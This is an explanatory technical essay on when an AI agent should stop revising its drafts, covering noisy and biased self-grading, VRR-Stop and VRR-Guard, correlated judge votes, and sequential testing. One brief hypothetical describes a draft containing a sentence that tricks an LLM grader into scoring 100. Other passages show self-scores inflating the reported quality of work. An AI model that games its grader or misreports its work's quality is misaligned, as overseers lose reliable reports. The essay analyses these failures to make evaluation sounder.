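The search equation from the house-selling problem still gives the agent's threshold, t, once estimates replace exact quality:

E[max(estimate of a new draft − t, 0)] = c.

Estimates vary less than true quality because shrinkage pulls them toward 60. Their SD is k times the SD of the scores, or 0.5 × 14.1 = 7.1, compared with 10 for true quality. For a normal curve with SD s, the left side of the equation equals s × [φ(z) − z(1 − Φ(z))], where z is the distance from the mean to t in SDs. Solving for t and reversing the shrinkage gives the score the agent should require, 60 + (t − 60)/k.

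| Cost per draft (points) | Threshold with exact scores | Estimated quality required with noise | Score required with noise | Average drafts, exact / noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 79.4 | 72.8 | 85.5 | 38 / 28 |
| 1 | 69.0 | 65.0 | 70.0 | 5.5 / 4.2 |
| 3 | 62.2 | 59.6 | 59.3 | 2.4 / 1.9 |

Noise raises the required score when drafts take little effort and lowers it when they take a lot. It makes further search less valuable, since the agent can no longer reliably recognize an excellent draft. This lowers the estimated quality at which the agent should stop, whatever the value of c. The drop is 6.6 points when c = 0.1 and 2.5 when c = 3. But noise also makes a high score weaker evidence of quality, so with k = 0.5, an estimate 12.8 points above the mean requires a score about 25.5 points above it.

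When each draft subtracts only a fraction of a point, the agent holds out for one far above average, and doubling that distance from the average raises the required score a lot. When each draft subtracts 3 points (c = 3), the agent will accept a roughly average draft. Doubling a distance near zero changes little, so the lower value of searching has the larger effect and the required score falls. The two effects cancel when c is about 1.4. At c = 3, the required estimate is slightly below the mean, and the required score is lower still because the agent should distrust low grades as well as high ones.

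At every cost in the table, the agent writes fewer drafts with noise than without it, even where its threshold is higher. *Persuaded Search* (Mekonnen, Murra-Anton and Pakzad-Hurson, 2023) describes a similar pattern in a model of buyers, where a searcher who learns nothing about the quality of the goods settles for less than one who sees it exactly. In the drafting example, an agent whose scores were pure noise should return its first draft.

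If an agent with c = 0.1 ignores the noise and applies the exact-score threshold of 79.4 to its noisy scores, nearly six in ten of its stops are premature, yet its average result after costs falls only from 72.8 to 71.8. The noise has a larger effect on the agent's estimate of its own work. It stops on an average score of 86, and if it takes that score at face value, it reports a draft worth 73 as one worth 86. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomized experiments, shows that the best correction for selection depends on whether the decision-maker aims to choose well or to report accurately.

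More accurate grading is worthwhile when c, the number of points deducted for each draft and its first grading, is small. With c = 0.1, grading each draft four times independently instead of once raises the value of the search from 72.8 to 77.0, before any deduction for the three extra gradings. Those gradings are worthwhile if the total deduction for them is less than about 0.2 points per draft, or 2c. They help less if much of the error recurs each time the same draft is graded.

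A threshold rule also requires that higher scores indicate higher expected quality. *Expert-Mediated Sequential Search* (Chhabra, Das and Sarne, 2013) assumes this in proving that threshold rules are optimal for a buyer who sees noisy signals and can pay an expert to reveal the true value. The normal model satisfies this assumption, but a language model's grades may not. Suppose a draft contains a sentence that tricks the grader into awarding 100, while drafts without such a sentence never score above 95. A score of 100 then indicates lower expected quality than a 90, and the agent should reject the draft.

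### When the agent does not know its own noise

Shrinkage requires the agent to know the mean quality of its drafts, their spread, and the size of its own errors. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online explanation, quotes Smith and Winkler as saying that a proper adjustment depends on understanding the uncertainty in both the estimates and the true values. Ben-Haim presents this requirement as the main problem with shrinkage and asks where the distributions would come from.

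An agent might try to measure its noise by grading each draft several times, but the scatter between those gradings includes only the noise that changes from one grading to the next. Suppose again that half of the noise variance recurs. Gradings of the same draft then have a variance of 50. Differences between drafts have a variance of 150, of which 100 is quality and 50 is recurring error, but the agent attributes all of it to quality. It therefore calculates k as 150/200 = 0.75 instead of 0.5, and shrinks an accepted score of 86.4 to about 80 instead of 73.

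Grading the accepted draft again would seem to confirm the mistake, because the new grade would contain the same recurring error and so would also average about 80.

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) makes a related argument about reliability statistics computed without correct answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded short science answers against checklists of ten points. A standard reliability coefficient was 0.522 for its verdicts and 0.523 for verdicts with no errors. The coefficient mostly reflected the answers, so it would have been a poor guide to how well the model graded. Errors that the model repeated within an answer looked like real differences between answers, and separating the two requires true labels or, for part of the problem, deliberate changes to the grading setup.

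The weight k depends as much on how widely the drafts vary in quality as on the grader's noise, so a developer can't measure it once and treat it as a fixed property of the model. Reliability varied in the same way in Zhu's simulations, where a grader that got 4.72% of its verdicts wrong had a reliability of anywhere from 0.01 to 0.68, depending on how much the answers differed in quality. Drafts from many different tasks probably vary more than drafts for a single task. If quality has an SD of 10 across a benchmark but only 5 among drafts for one request, a noise SD of 10 gives k = 0.5 for the benchmark and 0.2 for the request. With a mean quality of 60 in both cases, the estimate for a draft that scores 80 should then be 64, rather than the 70 obtained with the benchmark's k.

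Companies that run many experiments can learn these quantities from their own records. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) study how teams at Meta overestimate the effects of product changes they launch because those changes did best in trials. They warn that Bayesian estimates may be especially sensitive to the starting assumptions when selection is involved, and they adjust the amount of shrinkage for each experiment to limit the resulting error. A 2026 version by Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues reports less bias than existing methods, even when the assumptions are substantially wrong.

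An agent in a revision loop has less information for correcting its scores than Meta has for correcting its trial results. The agent may have only five drafts, while Meta has a long record of trials, each with a standard error calculated from its sample. Self-scores don't come with standard errors. Developers can supply some of the missing information by having people or tests grade a sample of past drafts from the same kind of task, then comparing those grades with the self-scores. Without this comparison, shrinkage is still better than taking the scores at face value, but the agent can't tell how much inflation remains.

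### Constant and growing bias

A constant bias of known size only shifts the threshold. If the agent knows that it overrates every draft by 5 points, it should raise its threshold from 85.5 to 90.5.

An unknown bias makes the agent stop at the wrong time. In the case with c = 0.1 and a required score of 85.5, an agent that believes it has no bias but overrates every draft by 10 points stops too early, and its average net result falls from 72.8 to 70.6. If it instead underrates every draft by 10 points, it writes 166 drafts on average when 28 would be best, and the result falls to 63.4. Underrating therefore reduces the result more in this example, though a cap on the number of drafts would limit the loss.

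The generous grader distorts the final report more. Its accepted drafts score 92.7 on average, but their true quality averages 71.3. Shrinkage with k = 0.5 lowers the estimate to 76.3, which is still 5 points too high because the formula removes only half of the grader's bias, which is unknown to the agent.

Biases of this size are plausible. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay grading, found that different models' average grades for the same essays differed by 15–33% of the scale, while pairs of trained human raters differed by at most 1%.

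A constant bias adds the same amount to every draft's score, so it doesn't change their order, and statistics that compare only rankings can't detect it. If an agent sets its threshold relative to its own past scores, the bias raises the threshold and the scores equally, and the agent stops when it would have without the bias. The adaptive rule of Kalayci and colleagues has this property because it compares each answer with other answers to the same prompt. The agent will still overestimate quality by the full amount of the bias.

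A fixed threshold fails when bias grows with each revision, because the score eventually reaches the threshold even if the work doesn't improve. Suppose the first draft has a true quality of 65 and an unbiased score, and each revision adds 3 points to the score without improving the work. The score reaches a threshold of 80 after five revisions, while the quality is still 65. Raising the threshold to 90 only delays the stop until the ninth revision. If each revision also lowered quality by 1 point, the score would rise by only 2 points each time and pass 80 at the eighth revision, when the quality was 57.

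Noise makes the agent stop earlier. If the noise has an SD of 10 and is drawn anew each round, about half of the runs with flat quality would pass by round 3 and 85% by round 5. Noise alone would eventually push the score over the threshold, since every round is another chance of a false pass, but growing bias makes a false pass more likely with each round.

Keeping the highest-scoring draft doesn't protect against a bias that grows each round, because the most recent drafts tend to score highest. If the agent knew that its bias grew by, say, 3 points a round, it could raise its threshold by the same amount. But it can't work out that rate from the scores alone, because a draft that really improved by 3 points a round would produce the same series.

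### When each draft builds on the last

The thresholds and draft counts in the tables hold only for fresh drafts, where every attempt comes from the same distribution. Inflated stopping, where passing scores overstate quality on average, also happens with revised drafts. Suppose the threshold is 80. A revised draft with a true quality of 70 passes only if the noise adds at least 10 points. A draft with a true quality of 85 fails only if the noise subtracts more than 5 points, and excluding those low scores makes the average noise in its passing scores positive. The same reasoning applies at any quality and however the agent produced the draft, as long as the noise is new each round and averages zero at that quality.

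If the agent overlooks a fault that survives into the next version, its scoring error carries over instead of being new each round. The error then acts like a constant bias for the rest of that run, and revising other parts of the work won't expose it.

Shrinkage also applies to revisions, but the score is pulled toward what the agent expects given its estimate of the previous draft. Suppose that estimate was 64 and revisions usually add 2 points, so the agent expects the new draft to be worth 66, with an SD of 4. If the new draft scores 84 with a noise SD of 10, the weight on that score is k = 16/(16 + 100) = 0.14, and the new estimate is 68.5. A fresh draft with the same score would have an estimate of 72. A sudden high grade after a series of mediocre ones therefore deserves less trust than the same grade on a new attempt, unless the revision was drastic enough to explain the jump.

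A single threshold on the latest score may no longer be the best rule, because two agents with the same latest score of 84 can have good reasons to decide differently if their earlier scores differed.

Hammar and colleagues avoid this difficulty because their scores are exact, so a lucky revision under keep-best is a real gain. When grades are noisy, the recorded score can rise in the same way even though the work hasn't improved. If the agent used its own noisy grades in their model, each lucky grade would count as permanent progress. With a noise SD of 10, the highest grade among ten equally good versions would be on average 15 points above their true quality.

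## Stopping when another revision is expected to do no good

An agent that stops only at a score threshold ignores what the next revision is likely to do. Suppose the agent merging the customer lists needs an 8 and grades its program at 7. It should keep revising if its revisions usually fix faults, but it may do better to return the program as it is if they often break programs that already work. To decide, the agent needs an estimate of how good the draft is and a forecast of how one more revision would change it. It should stop when the expected gain is no longer worth the resources another revision would use.

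### Forecasts for anytime algorithms

AI researchers worked out rules of this kind for anytime algorithms, programs that can return an answer whenever they are interrupted and whose answers improve with running time. *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms* (Hansen and Zilberstein, 2001) describes a monitor that decides when to interrupt the algorithm. The monitor uses a table, compiled from earlier runs, of the probability of reaching each level of quality after one more time step, given the current level. In its simplest form, it applies one-step look-ahead to these probabilities.

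Often the monitor can't observe quality and has to estimate it. In the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities, the program has the length of its current route but not the length of the best one. A 250-mile route might be the shortest possible for one set of cities and two and a half times the minimum for another, so length alone is a poor guide to how much the route can still improve. Hansen and Zilberstein argue that monitoring succeeds in such cases only if the designer finds a reliable way to estimate quality.

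Their algorithms improve with time, so the only reason to stop one is to save the resources it uses. A language model can turn a correct draft into a wrong one, which is a reason to stop it even when resources are unlimited.

### From votes to a decision

VRR-Stop, the stopping rule that Wu and colleagues propose, takes such damage into account. It treats each draft as either correct or wrong and tracks b, the probability that the current draft is correct given all the verdicts so far.

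In each round a judge, which may be the same language model, casts several pass/fail votes on the draft. Bayes' rule then updates the agent's belief. If the belief before the votes was b₀ and s of the n votes are passes, then

b/(1 − b) = b₀/(1 − b₀) × [(1 − m)/f]^s × [m/(1 − f)]^(n − s).

The left side is the odds that the draft is correct. Each pass multiplies those odds by (1 − m)/f, the rate at which correct drafts pass divided by the rate at which wrong ones do, and each fail multiplies them by m/(1 − f). In the first round, b₀ is the share of first drafts that are correct on similar tasks.

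The agent then works out what a revision would do. The draft is wrong with probability 1 − b and correct with probability b, so with repair rate r and damage rate d the expected change in the probability of a correct draft is

r(1 − b) − d·b.

This is positive when b is below the boundary

b* = r/(r + d).

Let b be the agent's belief that its current draft is correct, r the chance that a revision fixes a wrong draft, and d the chance that a revision breaks a correct one. The agent revises when b is below r/(r + d) and stops otherwise. If a correct answer is worth 1 and each revision subtracts c, this boundary falls to (r − c)/(r + d). After a revision, the belief becomes b(1 − d) + (1 − b)r, and the judge votes on the new draft.

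The boundary b* is also the share of drafts that would end up correct if an agent kept revising all of them forever. Each round of revision multiplies the distance between the correct share and b* by 1 − r − d. With r = 0.3 and d = 0.1, a share of 0.90 falls to 0.84, then 0.80, and levels off at 0.75, while a share that starts below 0.75 climbs toward it. If a draft's chance of being correct is already above b*, another revision is expected to lower it.

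The judge's error rates, f and m, don't appear in b*, because a revision's effect on a draft doesn't depend on how accurately the judge grades it. They affect how reliably the agent can tell which side of the boundary the draft is on.

### A worked example

Let r = 0.3 and d = 0.1, so that b* = 0.75. Suppose half of all first drafts are correct and a judge with f = 0.3 and m = 0.2 votes four times. A pass multiplies the odds that the draft is correct by 0.8/0.3, or 2.67, and a fail multiplies them by 0.2/0.7, or 0.29.

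| Passes out of four | Belief b | Expected change from revising | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.98 | −0.09 | Stop |
| 3 | 0.84 | −0.04 | Stop |
| 2 | 0.37 | +0.15 | Revise |
| 1 | 0.06 | +0.28 | Revise |
| 0 | 0.01 | +0.30 | Revise |

A fixed threshold of three passes would give the same decisions here, but not on easier or harder tasks. If 90% of first drafts are correct, two passes leave the agent's belief that its draft is correct at 0.84, and it should stop. If only 30% are correct, three passes raise that belief only to 0.70, and the agent should revise.

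With this judge, the agent needlessly revises the 18% of correct first drafts that get two passes or fewer, and it stops on the 8% of wrong ones that get at least three. A better judge, with f = m = 0.1, would reduce these figures to 5% and 0.4%. With a poor judge, f = 0.5 and m = 0.4, even four passes would raise the agent's belief that the draft is correct to only 0.67. That is below the boundary of 0.75, which is the same for all three judges, so the agent would revise after any result.

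### What the one-step view misses

VRR-Stop uses one-step look-ahead. This would be enough if the judge never voted again and r + d were at most 1, because a belief above the boundary would then stay above it after every revision. But new votes can push the belief about a revised draft below 0.75, where a second revision becomes worthwhile, and the one-step rule ignores the value of that option.

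Suppose the agent's belief that its draft is correct is 0.80. One more revision would lower it to 0.78, so under the rule the agent stops. If it revised anyway, it could take four free votes on the new draft and revise again if they left its belief below 0.75. The new draft would get three or four passes about 66% of the time, and 97% of such drafts are correct. In the other 34% of cases, only 41% of drafts are correct, and the second revision raises that to 55%. Overall, the agent would end with a correct draft about 83% of the time, compared with 80% if it stopped at once.

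This calculation assumes that r, d, f and m are known and the same for every draft and round, that the votes are independent, and that neither votes nor revisions cost anything. If each revision costs more than about 2% of the value of a correct answer, stopping at once is better.

The extra information accounts for most of the gain. An agent that got four more independent votes on its current draft, and revised only if they lowered the belief below 0.75, would finish with a correct draft 84% of the time. It would do as well if it revised once and returned the old draft unless the new one got at least three passes. VRR-Stop does neither, because it takes one batch of votes per draft and always returns the latest draft.

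One-step rules have done much worse elsewhere. Svegliato, Wray and Zilberstein (2018), in *Meta-Level Control of Anytime Algorithms with Online Performance Prediction*, timed a route-finding heuristic on travelling salesman problems with 50 to 90 cities. The one-step monitor of Hansen and Zilberstein lost 34–57% of the achievable value, net of a penalty for time, while their multi-step policy, which uses backward induction, lost only 2–4%. Anytime algorithms often go through steps with little or no improvement, and a one-step monitor that checks every tenth of a second can stop during such a pause even though progress would resume. A language model's revision is a much larger step, so pauses may matter less, although restructuring a program can also produce a pause before further improvement.

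An agent that knows its error rates can easily correct the short-sightedness of the one-step rule. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* points out that the agent needs to look two steps ahead only when the one-step rule calls for stopping, because a one-step decision to continue is always right. In VRR-Stop, the belief is a single number and the loop has only a few rounds, so the agent could compute the best multi-step rule in advance.

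### The GSM8K stress test

Wu and colleagues tested VRR-Stop with open-weight models of three to eight billion parameters, which are small and old by 2026 standards. In most settings, one model wrote, judged and revised the answers. The judge cast eight votes on each draft, and the loop allowed up to five revisions. The researchers set the penalty for each revision to zero, so the rule's only objective was to maximise the share of correct final answers.

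They estimated r and d from at most 300 pairs of drafts, each pair containing the draft before a revision and the draft after it, with every draft labeled correct or incorrect. They estimated f and m from the pattern of repeated votes, without labels. Each stopping decision used rates estimated on other problems.

The main test used 500 problems from GSM8K and the model Qwen2.5-3B. To make revision harmful, the researchers changed numbers or conditions in the copy of the problem they gave the model for revision, but gave the judge the original. Revision then damaged 79% of correct answers and repaired 32% of wrong ones, which puts the boundary at 0.29.

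On one problem, the first draft correctly divided 150 minutes into 15 ten-minute intervals and arrived at $75, but it got only four of the eight votes. In the copy used for revision, the intervals lasted 17 minutes, so the model changed the answer to $40. The new answer got six votes and the loop returned it. The model turned a correct answer into a wrong one at some point on 55% of the 500 problems, and 24% of these revisions won a majority of the votes.

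| Rule | Share correct | Average revisions |
|---|---|---|
| No revision | 0.700 | 0 |
| One revision | 0.246 | 1 |
| Five revisions | 0.116 | 5 |
| Stop when a majority of votes pass | 0.690 | 0.92 |
| Stop when at least 85% of votes pass | 0.562 | 1.92 |
| VRR-Stop | 0.722 | 0.72 |
| VRR-Stop's rule with the true error rates | 0.694 | 0.89 |

VRR-Stop beat always revising five times by 60.6 percentage points, but any rule that seldom revised would have won by a similar margin. Its 2.2-point lead over no revision is not statistically significant (95% interval −0.4 to 4.8). As the 85% threshold shows, a demanding standard can make results worse when revisions do damage, because it sends more correct drafts back for revision.

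VRR-Stop's lead of 3.2 points over majority voting is significant, but it seems to come from a mistake in the estimates. With the true rates, the belief for a first draft is 0.27 after four passes, just below the boundary, and 0.75 after five. The correct rule therefore treats first drafts as majority voting does, and the two score almost the same. VRR-Stop underestimated f by about 0.19. With the other rates unchanged, that error would make the agent accept a first draft with four passes, so it would revise less in a setting where revising did harm.

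### Results in other settings

The same researchers repeated the comparison with other models and tasks. MATH-500 is a set of competition problems, and BFCL tests whether a model calls software tools correctly. VRR-Guard is their fallback for when the estimates can't be trusted.

| Setting | b* | No revision | Five revisions | VRR-Stop | VRR-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-3B, problem unaltered | 0.95 | 0.740 | 0.875 | 0.845 | 0.810 |
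| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-3B, problem altered | 0.29 | 0.700 | 0.116 | 0.722 | 0.742 |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B, problem altered | 0.00 | 0.875 | 0.075 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| GSM8K, Mistral-7B, problem altered | 0.02 | 0.507 | 0.047 | 0.463 | 0.487 |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-8B, problem altered | 0.05 | 0.803 | 0.057 | 0.223 | 0.793 |
| MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.03 | 0.798 | 0.150 | 0.798 | 0.796 |
| BFCL, single calls, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.19 | 0.812 | 0.372 | 0.782 | 0.810 |

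When the model saw the unaltered problem, five revisions gave the best result. A revision damaged only 2% of correct answers and at first repaired 42% of wrong ones, so continuing carried little risk. VRR-Stop stopped earlier and scored three points lower, though it would compare better if the score included a penalty for each revision.

Revision can make answers worse even when the judge is good. On MATH-500, the judge was a separate model trained to check mathematical reasoning, with J = 0.77, but five revisions still reduced the share of correct answers from 0.798 to 0.150.

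In these settings the boundary was more useful than the votes. An agent could compare b* once with the usual share of correct first drafts, then revise five times if the share is below b* and never if it is above. It would revise only in the unaltered setting and average 0.767 over the seven rows, compared with 0.759 for VRR-Guard and 0.673 for VRR-Stop. Without the Llama row, this simple rule averages 0.761 and VRR-Stop 0.748. These settings favour the simple rule because b* is close to 0 or 1 in most of them, so the votes should rarely change the decision. The votes do help in the worked example, where b* is 0.75. Revising every first draft once gives a correct share of 0.60 there, and revising only those with two passes or fewer gives 0.63.

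The experiments also show that the repair and damage rates can change quickly. In the unaltered setting, the repair rate fell from 0.415 in the first round to 0.032 in the fifth, probably because the model fixed the easy mistakes first. In the main stress test, the correct share was 0.12 after three revisions, whereas constant rates would have left it at about 0.29.

Wu and colleagues then changed the conditions partway through a loop. They cut first drafts off at 256 tokens, so early revisions helped by completing them, and the share of correct answers rose from 0.45 to 0.87 after two rounds. From the third round the model saw altered problems, and the share fell to 0.12 by the sixth. VRR-Stop finished at 0.693, and the same rule given the true first-round rates finished at 0.720. Stopping every run after the second round would have given 0.867, but the first round's rates gave no way to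 predict the change in the third.

### A judge that can't tell right from wrong

VRR-Stop failed badly with Llama-3-8B as the judge. The model passed 39% of correct drafts and 36% of wrong ones, so J, the difference between those rates, was 0.03. Since 80% of first drafts were correct and revision damaged 94% of correct drafts, the agent should almost never have revised. The share of correct drafts stayed at 80.3% when the rule used the true rates but fell to 22.3% when it used estimated ones.

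The estimate of f was accurate, but m, the rate at which the judge fails correct drafts, was estimated at 0.077 when the true value was 0.609. Suppose a correct first draft gets three of eight passes, which is typical for this judge. With the true rates, the votes are almost uninformative, and the agent's belief that the draft is correct stays at 0.80. With the estimated rates, the judge would pass 92% of correct drafts, so five fails are strong evidence against the draft and the belief drops to about 0.002. A first draft would need at least five passes to avoid revision, and a correct one would get them only about 16% of the time. Wu and colleagues attribute the failure to a belief that was too high, but by their own formula the error in m made it too low.

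The method models the number of passes each draft received as a mixture of two groups, one with a pass rate of 1 − m and the other with a pass rate of f. Its estimates go wrong near J = 0 because the two rates are then nearly equal. If the groups pass 39% and 36% of the time, their counts overlap almost completely, and many other pairs of rates fit the data about as well. In this case, increasing the number of problems from 120 to 300 moved the estimate of m further from the truth, from 0.27 to 0.077.

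The method also assumes that votes on the same draft are independent. Zhang and Martinez tested the same kind of mixture model on 42 combinations of model, prompt and dataset, and it underestimated f + m in every one, by a median of 0.31. Repeated votes by one model tend to agree, so many drafts get either all passes or none, and the method then estimates that the judge is rarely wrong. The results for VRR-Stop fit this explanation, since the method underestimated f by 0.16 to 0.31 in all eight configurations with Qwen judges.

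A wrong estimate does no harm if it leaves the decision unchanged. For Mistral-7B, the method underestimated f by 0.66, but revision was so harmful that the rule still finished within 0.4 points of the result it got with the true rates. In simulations, estimation errors reversed the decision 18% of the time when J was at most 0.15 and the expected effect of a revision was within 0.10 of zero, but only 1.4% of the time when J was above 0.4 or the expected effect was larger than 0.30. In the Llama case, however, the rule chose to revise even though a revision would have lowered the correct share by about 0.74.

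### The keep-best fallback

VRR-Guard keeps the first draft unless a later draft gets at least δ more votes, where δ is a fixed margin. Any further draft must beat the new one by the same margin to replace it. This rule doesn't require estimates of f, m, r and d. Wu and colleagues set δ to 5, with eight votes per draft.

The margin protects a correct draft from a wrong one that happens to get lucky votes. If the votes are independent and J is not negative, the chance that a given wrong draft replaces a correct one is at most

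exp(−(nJ + δ)²/(2n)),

where n is the number of votes. For the Llama judge this bound is about 0.18, and the exact probability is 0.006. Even over five rounds, the chance of such a replacement stays below 3%. VRR-Guard got 0.793 of the answers right in this setting. Returning the draft with the most votes, with no margin, got only about 0.343.

With a margin of five out of eight, a draft with four or more passes can never be replaced, because a later draft would need at least nine. This helps when revisions are harmful, but it also blocks useful ones. In the unaltered GSM8K setting, the judge passed wrong drafts 44% of the time, so about half of the wrong first drafts would get at least four passes and become permanent. VRR-Guard reached 0.810 there, compared with 0.875 for returning the fifth revision.

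The fallback also doesn't determine when to stop. The agent goes through every allowed round and then chooses which draft to return. With Llama-3-8B, it used five revisions and 48 votes, and the result scored one point below the untouched first drafts. If the agent knows that its judge is uninformative and its revisions are harmful, it should return the first draft at once.

An agent needs labelled examples to know whether its judge can tell correct drafts from wrong ones. Wu and colleagues recommend comparing the judge's pass rates on drafts known to be correct and drafts known to be wrong, and using VRR-Guard if the rates are nearly equal. In the experiments they made this choice offline and ran the two methods separately, so the results don't show how well an agent would switch between them by itself. They also chose the margin by trying values from 0 to 8 on the same seven settings, which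 probably makes VRR-Guard look somewhat better than it is. Both the labels and the estimated rates apply to one combination of model, task and revision prompt, so an agent starting on unfamiliar work has neither.

### Votes that repeat the same mistake

The belief update multiplies the odds once for every vote, which is right only if each vote supplies new evidence. Suppose the judge in the worked example repeats its first verdict, so that four votes supply only as much evidence as one. Four passes should then multiply the odds by 2.67 only once, which raises the belief from 0.50 to 0.73 instead of 0.98. Because 0.73 is below the boundary of 0.75, the agent should revise the draft even though it passed all four votes.

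Some real judges come close to this example. The correlations that Zhang and Martinez measured imply that, across all the settings they tested, four votes would carry as much information as about 1.03 to 2.04 independent votes. An agent that treats the four votes as independent becomes too confident in its drafts after several pass votes and too pessimistic after several fail votes.

A developer can measure the correlation and allow for it. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compared the actual accuracy of majority votes by a single model with the accuracy predicted by assuming the votes were independent. The prediction was typically off by 8 percentage points on one benchmark and 9 on another. Correcting for correlated mistakes reduced the typical error to less than one point on both.

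A panel of different models solves only part of the problem, even if the models are strong. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) built ten judges from five small open-weight models with two prompts each, and asked them which of two responses was better. The ten carried about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, three much stronger models from different companies, were each right 91–93% of the time on one benchmark. But their mistakes had a correlation of 0.56, so together they carried about as much information as 1.4 independent judges.

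A more accurate judge can make up for this. If a judge had f = m = 0.08, one pass would raise a belief of 0.50 to 0.92, well above the boundary in the worked example, and the agent would hardly need a second vote. But a judge's accuracy depends on the task. Hossain and colleagues found that, on a set of safety comparisons, the same three frontier models were right only 71% of the time on average, and their majority vote was right 68% of the time.

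## Stopping only when repeated checks add up to enough evidence

An agent that stops at the first pass gives a wrong draft a new chance to get through in every round. Even if the check passes only 5% of wrong drafts, an agent that never writes a correct one has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, chance of at least one pass in ten rounds, assuming the verdicts are independent. If the check passes 30% of wrong drafts (f = 0.3), the chance is 97%. Sequential testing, the branch of statistics for data that arrives one piece at a time, offers a remedy. The agent keeps a running total of the evidence from both passes and fails, and accepts only when the total is high enough.

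### The problem of repeated looks

Researchers who test their data repeatedly as it comes in face the same problem. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe (1969), in *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data*, calculated how often such researchers would find an effect that doesn't exist. A test with a 5% error rate for a single look is wrong 14% of the time with five looks and 19% with ten. The rate rises more slowly than in the agent's case because each look reuses the earlier data. With no limit on the number of looks, a false finding is eventually certain.

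An agent's risk of a false pass over repeated checks depends on how its errors carry over between rounds. If the same fault survives every revision and the check either always catches it or always misses it, ten rounds are no riskier than one. If revisions make wrong drafts more persuasive, the risk can exceed 40%. In *When Should an AI Workflow Release?*, Cho and Sun (2026) prove a lower bound that doesn't require the rounds to be independent. If the chance of a false pass is at least c in each round, regardless of what happened in earlier rounds, the chance of at least one false pass in T rounds is at least 1 − exp(−cT). For c = 0.05 and ten rounds, this bound is about 39%.

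A developer could make each check stricter. If each round has a 0.5% chance of accepting a wrong draft, the total chance over ten rounds stays below 5%. But few checks can be that strict without failing many correct drafts, and the developer has to know the number of rounds in advance. The agent also can't stop on the combined evidence of several moderately good results in a row.

### Wald's test for a single draft

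Abraham Wald devised the sequential probability ratio test during the Second World War to inspect manufactured goods with fewer samples. An agent can apply the test to a draft by tracking the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the verdicts so far if the draft is correct, divided by their probability if it is wrong.

Suppose a check passes correct work 90% of the time and wrong work 30% of the time. Each pass multiplies the likelihood ratio of correct to wrong by 0.9/0.3 = 3, and each fail multiplies it by 0.1/0.7 = 1/7. Under Wald's formulas, an agent that wants to accept at most 5% of wrong drafts and reject at most 5% of correct ones should accept when the ratio reaches 0.95/0.05 = 19, reject when it falls to 1/19, and check again while it is in between.

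| Fails so far | Passes needed to accept | Passes at which the agent rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | none |
| 1 | 5 | none |
| 2 | 7 | 0 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 or fewer |

Three straight passes bring the ratio to 27, so the agent accepts. Two fails at the start bring it to 1/49, so the agent rejects. After one fail, four passes bring the ratio only to 81/7, or about 11.6, which is too low to accept, so the agent needs a fifth pass.

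Wald's limits are slightly stricter than necessary because the ratio usually jumps past them. In this example, the test accepts 3.4% of wrong drafts and rejects 1.8% of correct ones. It averages about 3.7 checks on a wrong draft and 4.1 on a correct one, whereas a fixed-size batch would need seven checks to keep both errors below 5%. Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* that no other test with error rates as low uses fewer checks on average, whether the draft is correct or wrong.

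Their proof assumes that the error rates are known and that each verdict is new, independent evidence about the same thing. Repeated votes by one model often aren't independent, as happened with VRR-Stop, and after a revision the verdicts are no longer all about the same draft. Suppose a draft passes twice, the agent revises it, and the new version passes once. The ratio is 27 and the test accepts, but two of the three verdicts are about the earlier draft. If the revision broke the program, the test still counts those two passes in favour of the broken version. Wu and colleagues account for this by adjusting the belief after each revision, which requires knowing the repair and damage rates.

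### A hypothesis about the task instead of the draft

Cho and Sun keep the evidence relevant by testing a claim that stays the same while the drafts change. Their null hypothesis is that this particular system of writer and checker can't solve this task, so every draft it returns is wrong. The agent returns its current draft once the evidence against this hypothesis is strong enough. If it reaches the round limit first, it returns nothing. This rule is meant to keep the chance of returning a draft on a task the system can't solve at or below a chosen level α.

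This does not limit the share of returned drafts that are wrong, because that share also depends on how many tasks are unsolvable. Suppose the agent returns a draft on 77% of solvable tasks and 10% of unsolvable ones. Unsolvable tasks then account for 2.6% of the returned drafts if they make up 17% of all tasks, and 34% if they make up 80%. The agent can also return a wrong draft on a solvable task.

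The method needs no model of how scores behave from round to round. It compares them with a pool of past failures. The developer runs the system on other tasks, uses a stronger check to find the wrong drafts, and keeps those that scored well on the ordinary check. Each new draft then gets a p-value:

p = (1 + number of pool scores at least as high as the new score) / (1 + size of the pool).

A small p-value means that few of the deceptive failures scored as well. Leaving out the obvious failures matters because a mediocre score would get a small p-value when compared with them. In Cho and Sun's coding study, when the pool contained all 309 wrong drafts, 42% of the drafts from a separate set of unsolved tasks got a p-value of 0.20 or less, though at most 20% should have. Using only the top 55% of the pool, or 170 drafts, reduced this to 11%.

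The agent converts each p-value into a multiplier f(p) and multiplies them together:

E = f(p₁) × f(p₂) × … × f(pₜ).

The function f is larger for smaller p-values, and it averages 1 when p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the p-values possible in the study, f is about 0.406 × p^(−0.7), so evidence grows when p is below about 0.28 and shrinks when p is above it.

| Tests passed out of 30 | p-value | Evidence multiplied by |
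|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.146 | 1.56 |
| 29 | 0.216 | 1.19 |
| 26 | 0.298 | 0.95 |

The running product E is an e-process, a measure of evidence that stays valid no matter when the agent chooses to stop. It works like the bankroll of a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets against the null hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, no round has a positive expected profit, so the gambler is unlikely ever to become rich. By Ville's inequality, the chance that E ever reaches 1/α is then at most α.

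Suppose the gambler stops on reaching 10 dollars or at the last round. Since no bet is favourable, the expected final amount is at most the original dollar. If the probability of reaching 10 dollars were greater than 10%, those cases alone would bring the average above one dollar. The probability of reaching 10 dollars at any point in the game is therefore at most 10%. Likewise, an agent that releases its draft when E reaches 10 has a false release rate of at most 10%, however many times it checks.

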